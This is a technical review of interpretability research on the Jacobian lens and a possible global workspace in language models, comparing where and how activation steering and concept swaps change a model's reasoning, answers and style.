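A concept can matter for one task but not another, even when the J-lens shows it in both. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight short passages, each in a recognisable language, and set four kinds of task. For a Spanish passage, they replaced the concept of Spanish with that of French across the question's tokens.

| Task | Result of the swap |
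|---|---|
| Name the language | "Spanish" becomes "French" |
| Answer a question that depends on the language, such as naming an author who wrote in it | "García Márquez" becomes "Victor Hugo" |
| Continue the passage | The model still writes fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage switches language | The model still notices an inserted French sentence |

"Spanish" appeared in the J-lens at similar rates in all four tasks, but the swap affected only two of them. A token's workspace role therefore depends on the question as well as the text.

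In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache see this result as agreeing with the neuroscientific theory they helped develop. In their account, information in the workspace is used for report and flexible thought, while routine skills run without it. Dehaene and Naccache are more cautious about models' descriptions of their own calculations. They note that earlier work by the same group at Anthropic found that a model's description of how it adds numbers had little to do with how it got the result.

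The choice of tokens could also explain part of the Spanish result. The swap covered the question but not the passage, so a model continuing the passage could still attend to tokens that indicated Spanish. The swap may therefore have failed because it was applied in the wrong place, whether or not continuation is automatic.

A second experiment avoided this difficulty by swapping at every token. Claude continued text with lines of a fixed width and broke the lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties did not move the line breaks. But when asked for the length of a line, Claude answered 46 before the swap and 65 after it. When asked for the first letter of that number, it answered "F" before the swap and "S" after it.

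The unchanged line breaks are weak evidence by themselves, because the J-space contained no numbers and so the swap had almost nothing to exchange. The more informative findings are that Claude could track line length without any readable count, and that asking about the count brought it into the J-space.

Experiments that remove the J-space instead of swapping concepts support the same division. At each token, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions across a band of layers, except those for words the model was about to write. With the widest band, accuracy on two-hop questions fell to near zero, while scores for multiple-choice knowledge questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage barely changed. But performance also fell on some tasks that don't look like multi-step reasoning, including translation and trivia questions, so it is hard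 to predict which tasks need the J-space.

### Which layers matter

Gurnee and colleagues number the layers from 0 to 100 by depth and place the workspace between about 38 and 92. J-lens readings are mostly noise below this range and mainly show the word the model is about to write above it. Within the range, the same concepts tend to persist across neighbouring tokens.

The lower boundary also appears in a measurement that doesn't use the J-lens. Gurnee and colleagues replaced a country's name with a blend of the input vectors for two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From around layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

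Layers inside the band differ too. In one test, a sentence implied France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre. Removing the France direction from layers 38–54 hardly affected the model's ability to name the country. But when told to name a different country, the model became roughly five times as likely to say France by mistake. Removing the direction from layers 75–92 made it less likely to say France under either instruction. Apparently, the model used the concept in the earlier layers to avoid the word and in the later layers to say it.

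The range of layers where steering works can be narrow, as in the study's arithmetic experiment, its closest match to additive steering that changes an inference. In Opus 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues took the average activation over prompts in which the first result was some other number, subtracted the average over prompts in which it was 21, and added the difference at a single layer. The final answer changed to fit the new number when they added the difference around layer 71, but not at earlier or later layers. The corresponding edit to 42 worked around layer 79. An experimenter who tried only layer 50 would have seen no effect and might have blamed the vector or the token.

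Unlike most steering vectors, each of these vectors subtracts the old value as it adds the new one, so it works partly like a swap.

### Format and position

Most of the evidence comes from swaps, usually at every token.

| Experiment | Edit | Tokens edited | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop questions | Swap | All | Inferred answer |
| Questions about France | Swap | All | Several related answers |
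| Spanish passage | Swap | The question | Report and inference, but not continuation |
| Implanted thought | Addition | One or all in the user's message | Report |
| Arithmetic steps | Addition | Unspecified | Calculated answer |

When a swap at every token succeeds, it shows that later layers read the concept in that format, but not which token they read it from. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, argues that the France test also shows that all the questions draw on one shared representation of the country, because the swap would have changed at most one answer if Claude kept a separate copy for each kind of question.

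That argument works for copies in different formats but not for copies at different tokens. If the city token and the end of the prompt both held France along the same direction, a swap at every token would change both copies, so every answer would change no matter which copy the model used. The test is therefore good evidence for a shared format, but it doesn't show which token's copy the model uses.

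Neighbouring tokens seem to hold different concepts. In one experiment, the model copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly while thinking about citrus fruits and calculating 3² − 2. The J-lens showed fruit at the "ook" of "crookedly" and the result of the calculation at the next word, "on". At tokens where one of these two tasks appeared among the top ten words, the other appeared only 9% of the time, against 29% in a control that compared separate prompts. A steering vector added at a random token could therefore land where the relevant concept is absent. But this evidence comes from lens readings, and Gurnee and colleagues did not edit the two tokens separately to see which one mattered.

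The study strongly supports one part of the claim about workspace roles, that reasoning draws on concepts in a particular format and at particular layers. It supports the part about tokens much less.

### Who did what to whom

Some conclusions depend on how concepts relate to each other. "The doctor treated the nurse" and "The nurse treated the doctor" contain the same concepts with the roles reversed. Gurnee and colleagues left open whether the J-space represents such roles or only a collection of separate concepts.

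Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, tested this on Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Blank and colleagues had already replicated the J-lens phenomenon on Qwen3.6-27B, so the basic findings aren't peculiar to Claude. Dawlah and colleagues used 2,400 sentences in which word order and grammar varied independently of who did what to whom. They trained a linear classifier, at a layer about three-quarters of the way up, to tell from the activation at the end of the sentence whether a person had performed the action or received it.

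| What the classifier read | Accuracy across the three models |
|---|---|
| Full activation | 0.975–0.989 |
| Activation without its J-space part | 0.949–0.984 |
| Random directions, as many as in the J-space part | 0.589–0.643 |
| J-space part | 0.573–0.587 |

Guessing would score 0.5, so the role was easy to read from the activation but almost impossible to read from its J-space part, and more flexible classifiers did no better. The high scores apply only to pairs of people that the classifier had seen in training. Classifiers trained on some pairs, such as doctor and nurse, failed on new ones, whichever part of the activation they read.

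Dawlah and colleagues also tried plain addition. They built a direction that made the model more likely to name a particular person as the one who acted, and added it at that person's token. In Gemma-3-12B this moved the log-odds of that answer by 0.94 in one direction and 0.99 in the other, while a random vector of the same size did almost nothing. The addition changed what the model said about roles, but there was no sign that it changed how the model had assigned them. If it had, its effect should have depended on who did what in the sentence, but it depended on this no more than the effect of a vector for someone the sentence didn't mention.

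A failed check weakens this negative result. To validate their editing method, Dawlah and colleagues swapped one person for another, such as doctor for nurse. The swap should have raised the new person's probability by at least 0.05, but it rose by only 0.0001 to 0.0048 in the three models, so the role edits may have been too weak. This swap also covered one token at one layer, while most of Gurnee and colleagues' swaps covered every token over a band of layers, so their success doesn't guarantee that the narrower edit will work.

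Removing directions gave the clearest contrast between positions. In Gemma-3-27B-IT, Dawlah and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at the person's token, and accuracy on questions about roles fell from 0.990 to 0.740. The same removal at the end of the sentence left accuracy at 0.991. Removing ten random directions at the person's token did little specific damage. After the J-lens removal at that token, the model still identified which person matched a professional cue 92% of the time, so the edit hadn't damaged all its information about the people.

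This is compatible with the classifier results, which came from the end of the sentence. Gemma-3-27B-IT may need something in the J-space at the person's token to work out the role, and then store the role elsewhere. The finding is limited to one model. Qwen3.6-27B showed no comparable damage, and the same edit also made Gemma-3-12B worse at matching a person to a cue.

### What the J-lens tends to detect

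The way the J-lens averages may explain why it misses some information that models use. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the average. If J is the lens's averaged matrix, its response to a small nudge along a direction v has length

‖Jv‖ = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

where a(v) is the average size of the individual responses. The factor ρ_τ(v) measures how steady the response is from one later token to the next, and ρ_c(v) measures how similar it is across contexts. Both lie between 0 and 1.

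For example, suppose a nudge along a direction always produces a response of length 1, but the response points one way in half the contexts and the opposite way in the other half. The responses cancel, so ρ_c is 0 and the J-lens detects nothing, even though the direction has a strong effect in every context.

In tests on four open models, Ostrow and colleagues found that the leading directions of the J-lens scored higher than random directions on all three factors. Standard methods for finding important directions, such as principal component analysis, were much worse at ordering directions by these factors. Ostrow and colleagues take no position on whether the result is a global workspace. Their theory implies that a direction can survive the averaging however much of the variance in activations it explains, so the small size of the J-space isn't in itself evidence of a workspace.

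The theory may explain why roles are hard to read in the J-space. The effect of marking the doctor as the person who acted depends on the rest of the sentence, so averaging over contexts could remove much of that effect. Ostrow and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is correct, a vector for a role might change a model's reasoning at a token where the J-lens shows nothing relevant.

The averaging also treats every source token alike and favours effects that stay steady over distance, so the lens is better at finding concepts that a model can use from many positions than at finding which position it uses in a given prompt. Finding that position requires editing one token at a time.

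## Steering at the token that carries the concept

The idea that a model stores facts about a subject at a particular token comes from research on factual recall. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model a prompt about a named subject and added noise to the subject's tokens, so that the model no longer gave the correct answer. Then they restored the original activation at one token and layer at a time, left everything else corrupted, and measured how far the correct answer recovered.

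On average, restoring the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect over a range of layers. That token is the first that can attend to the whole name. But for Madame de Montesson the decisive word was "Madame", and in one case no token of the name stood out.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) found that the model then fills the subject's representation with many of the subject's attributes, mainly through the feedforward parts of the lower layers. Attention extracts the requested attribute and carries it to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues tested this by blocking attention between chosen positions at chosen layers. This method finds critical connections but can miss others, because information could already have crossed in earlier layers.

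The last subject token was important in both GPT-J and models based on Qwen, but model families differ in which component matters most. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) found that in GPT-J, feedforward layers are important at the last subject token and attention is important at the end of the prompt. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early attention layers matter more than feedforward layers in models based on Qwen.

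These experiments restored activations or blocked connections. They did not show that changing one concept at the subject's token, without changing the rest of the activation, would make the model reason from the new concept.

### The Dallas question

Zahedi and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it with questions like "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". They wrote 46 questions about US cities and another 51 that asked for the capital of the country containing a city outside the US. The tests used only the 25 US questions and 30 non-US questions that the model answered correctly. In most of its errors, the model gave the intermediate answer instead of the capital, such as "Florida" when asked about Tampa.

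At the city token, the J-lens ranks the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7, while the logit lens does so only from layer 22. At the last token, "is", the state becomes readable at around layer 23 and the capital at around layer 27. These readings alone would therefore suggest two places to edit, the city token and the last token.

Zahedi and colleagues replaced Texas with California at the token "Dallas" in layer 21, adding four times as much California as the Texas they removed. The model gave "Austin" a probability of 92% before the edit and "Sacramento" 89% after it. They repeated this with other pairs of places and counted how often the model gave the capital of the new state or country.

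| Edit at a single token | US cities | World cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, using J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap, using logit-lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits of the city token never worked. The J-lens swap did about as well as copying the entire activation from a question about the other city, so a better direction could hardly have done better. The US figure comes from 40 pairs, with a 95% confidence interval of 82–100%. These rates aren't directly comparable with those for Claude, because the Claude swaps covered every token and used different questions and strengths.

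Swapping the city worked less often than swapping the state, even though the prompt names only the city. This suggests that later tokens use information about the state from the "Dallas" token more than they use the city's name.

The results for the world questions are less clear. At the last token, the capital appeared before the country or at the same point in 77% of them, as it would if the model had memorised a direct link from city to capital. In the US questions, the state appeared before the capital 92% of the time. But swapping the country worked in 98% of pairs, and it should have had no effect if the model relied only on a memorised link. Either the model uses the country, or a strong enough swap overrides the link.

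### Finding the handoff

Steering at the token that carries the concept works only until attention has copied the concept to later tokens. To find the layer where this happens, Zahedi and colleagues used activation patching. They asked the same question about Oakland instead of Dallas, then replaced the activation at "Dallas" with the one at "Oakland", repeating this for every layer.

Copying at the city token changed the answer only up to layer 24, while copying at the last token changed it only from layer 25 onwards. In these questions, the information that determines the answer has therefore moved from the city to the end of the prompt by layer 25.

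The latest layer at which an intervention works depends on the prompt. In a simpler format that lists countries and their capitals, copying Japan's activation over Russia's changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21, but the answer stayed "Moscow" from layer 22 on. A vector added at layer 23 could therefore work for one kind of question and fail for another, even in the same model and at the correct token.

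### Why the last token failed

On the Dallas question, the swap at the last token made the model output "California". Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of the state at the city token. A lens reading is therefore not enough to choose where to edit.

The failed swap is good evidence about how the unedited model gets its answer, but weaker evidence about what a vector added at the last token could do. A swap can exchange only what is present, and before about layer 23 the last token carries little information about Texas. By the time it carries enough, few layers remain to look up a capital. An added vector doesn't need Texas to be present, so it could write California at the last token in layer 10, for example, and later layers might use it. Zahedi and colleagues did not try this.

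The swap also makes its own effect harder to measure. Near the top of the model, the J-lens direction for "California" becomes similar to the direction that makes the model output "California", so that word can outrank "Sacramento" even if the edit has also made "Sacramento" more likely. Removing Texas at the last token without replacing it would be a cleaner test of whether the model's answer depends on it there.

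### Setting the answer or changing the premise

The same study compared two ways of changing the answer "Paris" to "Tokyo". The prompts gave five worked examples and ended with "Q: France" and "A:". One method added a "Tokyo" vector at the last token, as long as the activation there. The other swapped France for Japan at the token "France", with strength 2, and the model then had to compute the capital. Zahedi and colleagues tested both methods with logit-lens and J-lens directions on four tasks.

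| Task | Push at the last token works from layer (logit lens) | Push at the last token works from layer (J-lens) | J-lens swap at the word's own token | Copying that token's whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 7 | 28 | 73% | 99% |
| Product to company | 6 | 30 | 45% | 95% |
| Word to opposite | 7 | 22 | 0% | 80% |
| English to French | 8 | 27 | 1% | 88% |

A push counts as working when the chosen word becomes the top prediction for at least 90% of items. The swap rates are for the best layer, which was 20 or 21 for the first two tasks. Logit-lens directions worked best for the push but did worse on the swap, succeeding in only 2% and 16% of pairs at those layers.

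The two directions have different effects because the lenses capture different things about a word. The logit-lens direction represents the word in the form the top layer uses to predict it. When this direction is added at the last token, it passes through the residual stream largely intact, and the model predicts the word. The J-lens direction is an earlier form that later layers tend to convert into the word, so it works as an input to further computation. For the same word, the two directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 8 (cosine similarity 0.06). The similarity rises to 0.31 at layer 20 and 0.79 at layer 33, and steering with the J-lens direction starts to work as the two converge.

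Steering at the last token can succeed every time without changing any premise. Similarly, the last token in the box example had the most capacity to affect the output but little alignment with the concept. When a swap at "France" failed, the model usually kept its original answer. The position was right, since copying the whole activation at that token nearly always worked, but a badly chosen position would look the same.

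### Words without a usable direction

The last two tasks, finding a word's opposite and finding its French translation, separate the effect of position from the effect of direction more clearly. In both, the model has to read the word from the word's own token. Replacing the activation at that token with another word's activation usually worked, but swaps with either lens succeeded in at most 7% of cases.

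The J-lens ranks a country first or second at its own token from layer 1 onwards, but it ranks the words in the other two tasks only about 200th at layer 4. Words with many dictionary senses, such as "flat" with 24, rank worse than words with few, such as "decorative" with one. Zahedi and colleagues attribute this to the lens's averaging over contexts. A name has much the same effect in every context, but the effect of a word with many senses varies until the model has used the context to settle on one sense, at around layer 16.

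By then few layers remain before the handoff, when information about the word passes to later tokens. Swapping "undue" for "rural" made the model answer "urban", but only in layers 18 to 20. At layer 12 the lens decoded both tokens as formatting symbols, and by layer 21 the handoff had already happened. This was the only one of 100 pairs of opposites for which a swap worked. For "comfortable", the lens first ranked the word in its top five at layer 23, after the handoff, so the swap could not succeed at any layer.

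These failures are also relevant to the claim about workspace roles. Copying an activation gives the same result as adding the difference between the new activation and the old one. So in the early layers, adding a suitable vector at a token where the J-lens doesn't show the concept changes the model's inference. That vector is tailored to one pair of prompts. If a fixed vector, averaged over many prompts, had the same effect, it would be a counterexample to the claim. The study doesn't rule this out, and the obvious vector to try is a difference-of-means vector for each word.

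### From swaps to additions

These results come from one small model, tested on short, fixed-format prompts with single-token words and questions it already answered correctly. A pilot on the even smaller Gemma-3-1B showed the same contrast between pushes and swaps for countries and capitals. The larger gap in the evidence for additive steering is that Zahedi and colleagues added vectors at the last token but tested only swaps and copies at the token that names the entity.

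At strength 4, a swap that removes one unit of Texas adds four units of California, so most of the change is an addition. Unlike a fixed steering vector, the addition scales with the amount of Texas already there. We can't tell from these swaps how much the removal contributes.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured the two halves separately in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, using concepts whose names span several tokens, such as "black hole". One prompt is about what surrounds an object whose gravity traps light, and the model must infer a black hole to answer "event horizon". The researchers paired each prompt with another about the same relation that implied a different concept, which gave 2,400 trials on each of five models with 8 to 70 billion parameters.

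To get a direction for a concept, researchers told the model to remember the concept and then gave it an unrelated sentence about Paris. They averaged the activations over words in that sentence and subtracted the usual activation at each position. The direction therefore comes from tokens that are unrelated to the concept but at which the model still represents it.

Full replacement removed the old concept from the last 12 tokens of the prompt and added the new one at the last n tokens, where n is the number of tokens in the new concept's name. The strength of the addition matched the amount of the new concept in the paired prompt, so it was not tuned to produce the desired result. The table gives the range across the five models for the J-lens version.

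| Edit | New answer enters the top ten | Old answer stays in the top ten | New answer in, old answer out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 28–60% | 4–32% | 16–59% |
| Add the new concept only | 20–58% | 8–49% | 7–55% |
| Remove the old concept only | 4–5% | 30–43% | 1–2% |
| Add a random direction of matched strength | 2–5% | 90–97% | 1–2% |

Averaged over the models, adding the new concept brought the new answer into the top ten in 40% of trials, compared with 46% for full replacement, which also removes the original concept. The new answer came in and the old one dropped out in 28% of trials with addition alone and 40% with full replacement. Most of the effect of introducing the new answer therefore comes from addition, while removal mainly stops the original concept from competing with it.

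Removing the old concept helped more in Qwen3.6-27B, where it raised the rate of clean replacement from 7% to 16%, than in Llama-3.3-70B, where it raised the rate from 55% to 59%. In a model like Qwen3.6-27B, an addition could fail because the old concept is still active, even if the vector and the token are both right.

Gong and colleagues made these additions at the end of the prompt, where the swaps in Gemma failed. The prompts may explain the difference. "Dallas" names a place whose state the model can look up at once, whereas a description of a black hole becomes complete only near its end, so its last few tokens may carry the concept. Gong and colleagues' edits also covered several layers, and reaching the top ten is easier than becoming the top answer. They did not try the same additions at earlier tokens, so their results don't establish which positions matter, but they do show that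 the Dallas result doesn't apply to every edit at the end of a prompt.

### Saying a concept instead of using it

Writing a concept into a model more forcefully can make the model name the concept more often but reason from it less. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, found this in Mamba models, which have no attention and instead carry information along the text in a recurrent state, a memory they update at each token. They also tested Nemotron-3.5, which combines Mamba layers with attention, and Pythia, an ordinary transformer.

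They compared two kinds of edit. With a and b as unit-length directions for the old and new concepts, coordinate exchange trades the amounts of a and b in an activation x. This is the same as

x′ = x − 2 (d·x / d·d) d,  with d = b − a

If x contains more of the old concept than the new, the edit moves it towards the new one. If x happens to lean towards the new concept already, the edit moves it away. Wang and Reid's alternative, sign-guarded steering, is

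x′ = x + |x·a| (b − a)

The absolute value ensures that the edit moves the activation from the old concept towards the new one. The edit raises b·x − a·x by 2|x·a|(1 − a·b), which is never negative.

In one test, the models had to name a member of a category, such as a country, and the score was how often the new concept entered the top five predictions. In the other, they answered 90 two-hop questions, and the score was how many answers fitted the new concept.

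| Model | New concept named: exchange | New concept named: sign-guarded | Fitting two-hop answers: exchange | Fitting two-hop answers: sign-guarded | Sign-guarded edit made the model output the concept itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 61% | 75% | 5 of 90 | 2 of 90 | 72 of 90 |
| Mamba-1 | 19% | 96% | 6 of 90 | 4 of 90 | 55 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 34% | 99% | 7 of 90 | 6 of 90 | 37 of 90 |
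| Mamba-3 | 28% | 93% | 6 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 74 of 90 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 21% | 100% | 15 of 90 | 1 of 90 | 73 of 90 |

For example, when the guarded edit replaced Einstein with Newton in a question about a first name, all four recurrent models answered "Newton" instead of "Isaac". A milder rule, which drops the absolute value, gave 31 fitting answers on Nemotron-3.5, and the model still named the new concept in 94% of trials. Whether steering makes a model mention a concept is therefore a poor predictor of whether the model will reason with it.

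All these edits covered every token of the prompt, so the experiment compares ways of writing the concept rather than where to write it. It still suggests that writing at every token is risky, because a strong concept direction at the last token can become the answer. The same thing happened when the swap at the end of the Dallas question produced "California". Wang and Reid do not identify the cause, but repeating the edit without the last token would test whether that token is responsible. The guarded edits also differed in size from the exchanges, and the unedited models answered only 19 to 49 of the 90 questions correctly, so edit size or weak models may explain part of the failure.

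The results also depended on which part of the model was edited. In Mamba-3, guarded steering of the recurrent state alone gave 16 fitting answers, one of which the model already gave without any edit. Editing the residual stream as well gave none. On one question, replacing elephant with snake in the state alone produced the correct new answer, "tongue", but editing both produced "snake".

### The same vector at image and text tokens

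The most direct comparison of token positions for adding a fixed vector comes from a model that reads images. In *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) started with GLM-5.2, a 743-billion-parameter language model that can't process images by itself. They kept its weights unchanged and trained a small network to turn an image encoder's output into vectors that GLM-5.2 receives as if they were tokens. Each of these tokens corresponds to a patch of the picture, so we can tell exactly which ones show a dog.

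The J-lens reads "dog" at the dog's patches from early layers and "grass" at the patches around it. Lee and colleagues added the J-lens direction for "cat" at the dog's patches, with a strength of 0.2 times the average length of the activations there. They tested two layers, one at a time, on each of 12 images. The score for "cat" overtook the score for "dog" in 22 to 24 of the 24 combinations, and the model's written answers changed to "cat". The model still reported the dog's colour correctly in 11 of 12 cases, so the edit had not erased its other information about the animal.

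Adding the same direction at the text tokens of the question changed none of the answers. Lee and colleagues also describe a control that adds it at background patches, but they report no result for it. Without that result, the experiment compares image tokens with text tokens but doesn't compare tokens that hold the concept with other image tokens.

The direction itself may account for some of the difference. Lee and colleagues computed it from 23 images, and image and text tokens point in quite different directions in the lower layers. The cosine similarity between their averages is 0.02 at the input and 0.46 at layer 12. A "cat" direction computed from images may therefore fit text tokens poorly, regardless of their content. The two edits may also have differed in total size, because the strength was set per token and the question and the dog may cover different numbers of tokens.

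Other directions failed at the correct patches. A random vector, the logit-lens direction (the output layer's vector for "cat"), and the difference between average activations for cats and dogs each changed at most one of the 24 results. The logit-lens direction also did badly at the country's token in Gemma. The difference of means is the standard recipe for a steering vector, so an experimenter who tried only that might have concluded that the dog's patches were the wrong place to steer.

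Smaller models did not show this effect. In Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the J-lens direction changed at most one of 12 results at any strength, although these models named the animals correctly without the edit. The J-lens also read their image tokens poorly, which fits the pattern in Gemma, where swaps failed on words that the lens could not read. The Qwen3 models differ from GLM-5.2 in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that this kind of steering needs a large model. In all of these models, the task was to name what is in the picture, which requires reading the concept from the image tokens but not inferring anything further from it.

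## Steering everywhere, briefly or at random positions to change style and behaviour

The tone or sentiment of a text comes from many separate word choices, and a steering vector can influence each one at the position where the model makes it. No particular token carries politeness, for example, whereas a model naming the animal in a picture has to read it from the tokens that show the animal.

Suppose the model has a 2% chance of writing a warm word at each of 100 positions in an answer, and steering a position raises that chance to 6%. If the positions don't affect one another, the answer contains an average of two warm words without steering, six with steering at every position, and four with steering at any half of the positions. In the Dallas question, by contrast, the effect of steering half of the tokens depends on whether they include the city.

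In real text, the positions affect one another because each word becomes context for the words after it, so a few early edits may have a larger effect than this calculation predicts.

### How much steering each placement tolerates

Gao and colleagues measured how strong a steering vector must be, at each of four placements, to corrupt a model's text. They made difference-of-means vectors for 100 concepts, such as C/C++ syntax, and added them in Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-2-7B-Chat while the models wrote answers of up to 32 tokens. A larger model labelled each answer as normal, related to the concept or corrupted, and agreed with a human annotator on 94% of a sample. Their "maximum factor" is the lowest strength at which most answers became corrupted, so safe strengths lie below it.

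| Tokens steered | Breaking strength, Gemma | Breaking strength, Llama | Total added in Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 | 156 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 | 100 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 | 1,600 |

The last column multiplies the strength by the number of steered tokens, for an illustrative prompt of 20 tokens and an answer of 32.

The same steering strength has different effects at different placements. A strength of 3 at every token breaks Gemma's text, but at the last prompt token alone it is only 6% of the breaking strength. Testing every placement at 3 might therefore make the last token look like a bad place to steer, while testing them all at 50 might suggest that global steering produces only nonsense. Matching the total amount added doesn't help either, since the totals range from 50 to 1,600. It is fairer to tune the strength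 separately for each placement and compare the effects at the same level of fluency.

The attention calculation explains part of the pattern, because a later token receives the full value shift when every token is steered and only a fraction of it when only one is. It doesn't explain why the models tolerated as much steering at all the output tokens as at a single prompt token. Steering only the output leaves the question intact, which may help, but Gao and colleagues did not test this. Their figures are also rough because they give one limit per model for experiments at two different layers.

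### Choosing tokens by coin flip

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether steering needs to cover every token at all. They built their vectors with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each target (toxicity, fear or sadness), they took the ten features that were most elevated in texts of that kind compared with neutral ones, and combined their directions into a single unit-length vector v. At each token t they then flipped a weighted coin:

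h′_t = h_t + m_t αv

Here m_t is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. They chose α while steering every token and kept it fixed as they lowered p, so they did not strengthen the vector to compensate for steering fewer tokens.

In Llama-3.1-8B, steering half of the tokens kept more than 95% of the full reduction in toxicity. Steering emotions took more tokens, with 70% of them giving over 75% of the full effect. The detailed results for Gemma-2-2B show a larger gap between the tasks.

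| Share of tokens steered | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| 29% | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| 49% | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| 71% | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| 87% | 0.263 | 0.251 |

Steering 49% of the tokens gave 90% of the toxicity reduction achieved by steering 87%, but only 43% of the gain in fear. Fear rose at least in proportion to the number of steered tokens, much as in the warm-word calculation, while toxicity fell sharply after the first few edits and then levelled off. Both scores are probabilities from a classifier, which don't necessarily change in line with the number of toxic or fearful words. Still, the general claim that steering a fraction of the tokens is enough fits toxicity much better than fear.

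Steering fewer tokens also did less damage to the text. Repetition rose with the share of tokens steered, and so did perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text. The best steering strength was higher when a smaller share of tokens was steered, which agrees with the higher limits Gao and colleagues found for a single token.

In a second method, Eshraghi and colleagues used one coin flip per text to decide whether to steer an opening block of 32 or 64 tokens. They define the block as part of the prompt, but it apparently covers the start of the answer, because doubling its length roughly doubles the share of generated tokens it covers.

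With a 90% chance of heads, the 32-token block covered 27% of all tokens and reduced toxicity by 0.230, compared with 0.193 for scattered edits to 29% of tokens. This difference is only suggestive because it is about as large as the spread in the results. Extending the block to 64 tokens barely changed the toxicity reduction (0.232) but raised the gain in fear from 0.070 to 0.135. The opening seems to determine whether a text turns toxic, while fear keeps growing as long as steering continues.

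### Spending a fixed budget of edits

*Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing tokens at random, regardless of what each token already represents, with rules that choose tokens by their activations. Each rule had the same budget p, the share of tokens it could steer.

Their simpler rule, contrastive feature projection, measures how far each activation already points towards the desired behaviour:

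s_t = h_t·u

The vector u is v to promote a behaviour and −v to suppress it. The rule steers a token if s_t falls below a threshold, which the researchers set so that the rule uses its full budget.

Their other rule, called CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It rescales s_t to a standard score ŝ_t, sets a target s*, and computes

e_t = s* − ŝ_t

ē_t = (1 − β) ē_{t−1} + β e_t

p_t = p₀ + κ_p e_t + κ_i ē_t

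where e_t is the current shortfall, ē_t is a running average of recent shortfalls, and p_t, limited to between 0 and 1, is the chance of steering the token. The constant p₀ sets the overall budget. With β = 0.2, the average covers roughly the last five tokens, so a long drift away from the target attracts more steering than a single stray word.

On Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, both rules changed toxicity, fear and sadness more than steering at random positions or where the model was most uncertain about its next word. With the smallest budgets, their effects were two to three times as large. CLABS achieved 89–92% of the full effect on the emotions by steering about half of the tokens.

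Most of the advantage over a constant steering probability came from using the current token's shortfall. In an ablation on toxicity in Gemma, with half of the tokens steered, a constant probability reduced toxicity by 0.12. Using only the running average reduced it by 0.15, using only the current shortfall by 0.21, and using both by 0.24.

Selecting tokens with CLABS also preserved the quality of answers to ordinary instructions. When the toxicity vector was added to half of Gemma's tokens, perplexity was 23.9 with CLABS and 30.2 with random selection. It was 23.0 without steering and 41.2 when every token was steered. GPT-5 mini, acting as a judge, preferred the CLABS answers to unsteered ones 56% of the time, compared with 43% for answers steered at every token.

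These rules for promoting an emotion add the vector where that emotion is weakest, because adding a fear vector to a token that already expresses fear has little effect. Anchored steering does the opposite and adds the vector at the token that holds the concept to be changed.

Suppressing toxicity is different because the edit largely removes the toxicity already present, as the first half of a swap does. After adding αv, Eshraghi and colleagues restored the activation's original length and kept its component along v between 0 and 40. For toxicity in Gemma, α was −35, so a token with a toxic component of 10 would drop to 0 rather than −25. Steering a token with no toxic component changes little, so any rule that picks the most toxic tokens has a built-in advantage.

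### Making one token do the work of two

If steering an opening block is enough for some behaviours, steering a single token might be too. A written instruction already works without continued intervention, because it stays in the prompt and later tokens attend to it. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that an edit to an existing token can replace an added token, using a construction that merges the two.

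For a single attention head, let a_j be the exponential of token j's attention score before the softmax divides by the total, and let u_j be its value. If A is the sum of these weights over the existing tokens, adding a prompt token p gives the output

o = (Σ a_j u_j + a_p u_p) / (A + a_p)

The head produces the same output without p if an existing token n takes on the weight a_n + a_p and the value (a_n u_n + a_p u_p) / (a_n + a_p). The following displacement of h_n achieves both:

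r = c (h_p − h_n) + t z,  with c = a_p / (a_n + a_p)

The term c (h_p − h_n) moves the token's value to the required blend. The value matrix maps the vector z to zero (W_V z = 0), so adding z changes the token's key but not its value. The number t is chosen to raise the attention score by ln((a_n + a_p)/a_n). For example, if the prompt token would have received three times the weight of token n, c is 0.75 and the score must rise by ln 4, about 1.39. This works as long as some such z affects the attention score between the reader's query and the key.

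Merging the two tokens gives every reader the same blend, whereas separate tokens let one reader attend to the instruction and another to the original word. The match therefore stays exact for a new reader only if its query differs from the old one solely in directions that don't affect the relevant scores. A query with d entries has at least d − 2 such directions. If the queries also differ in other directions, the error grows at most in proportion to the size of that difference.

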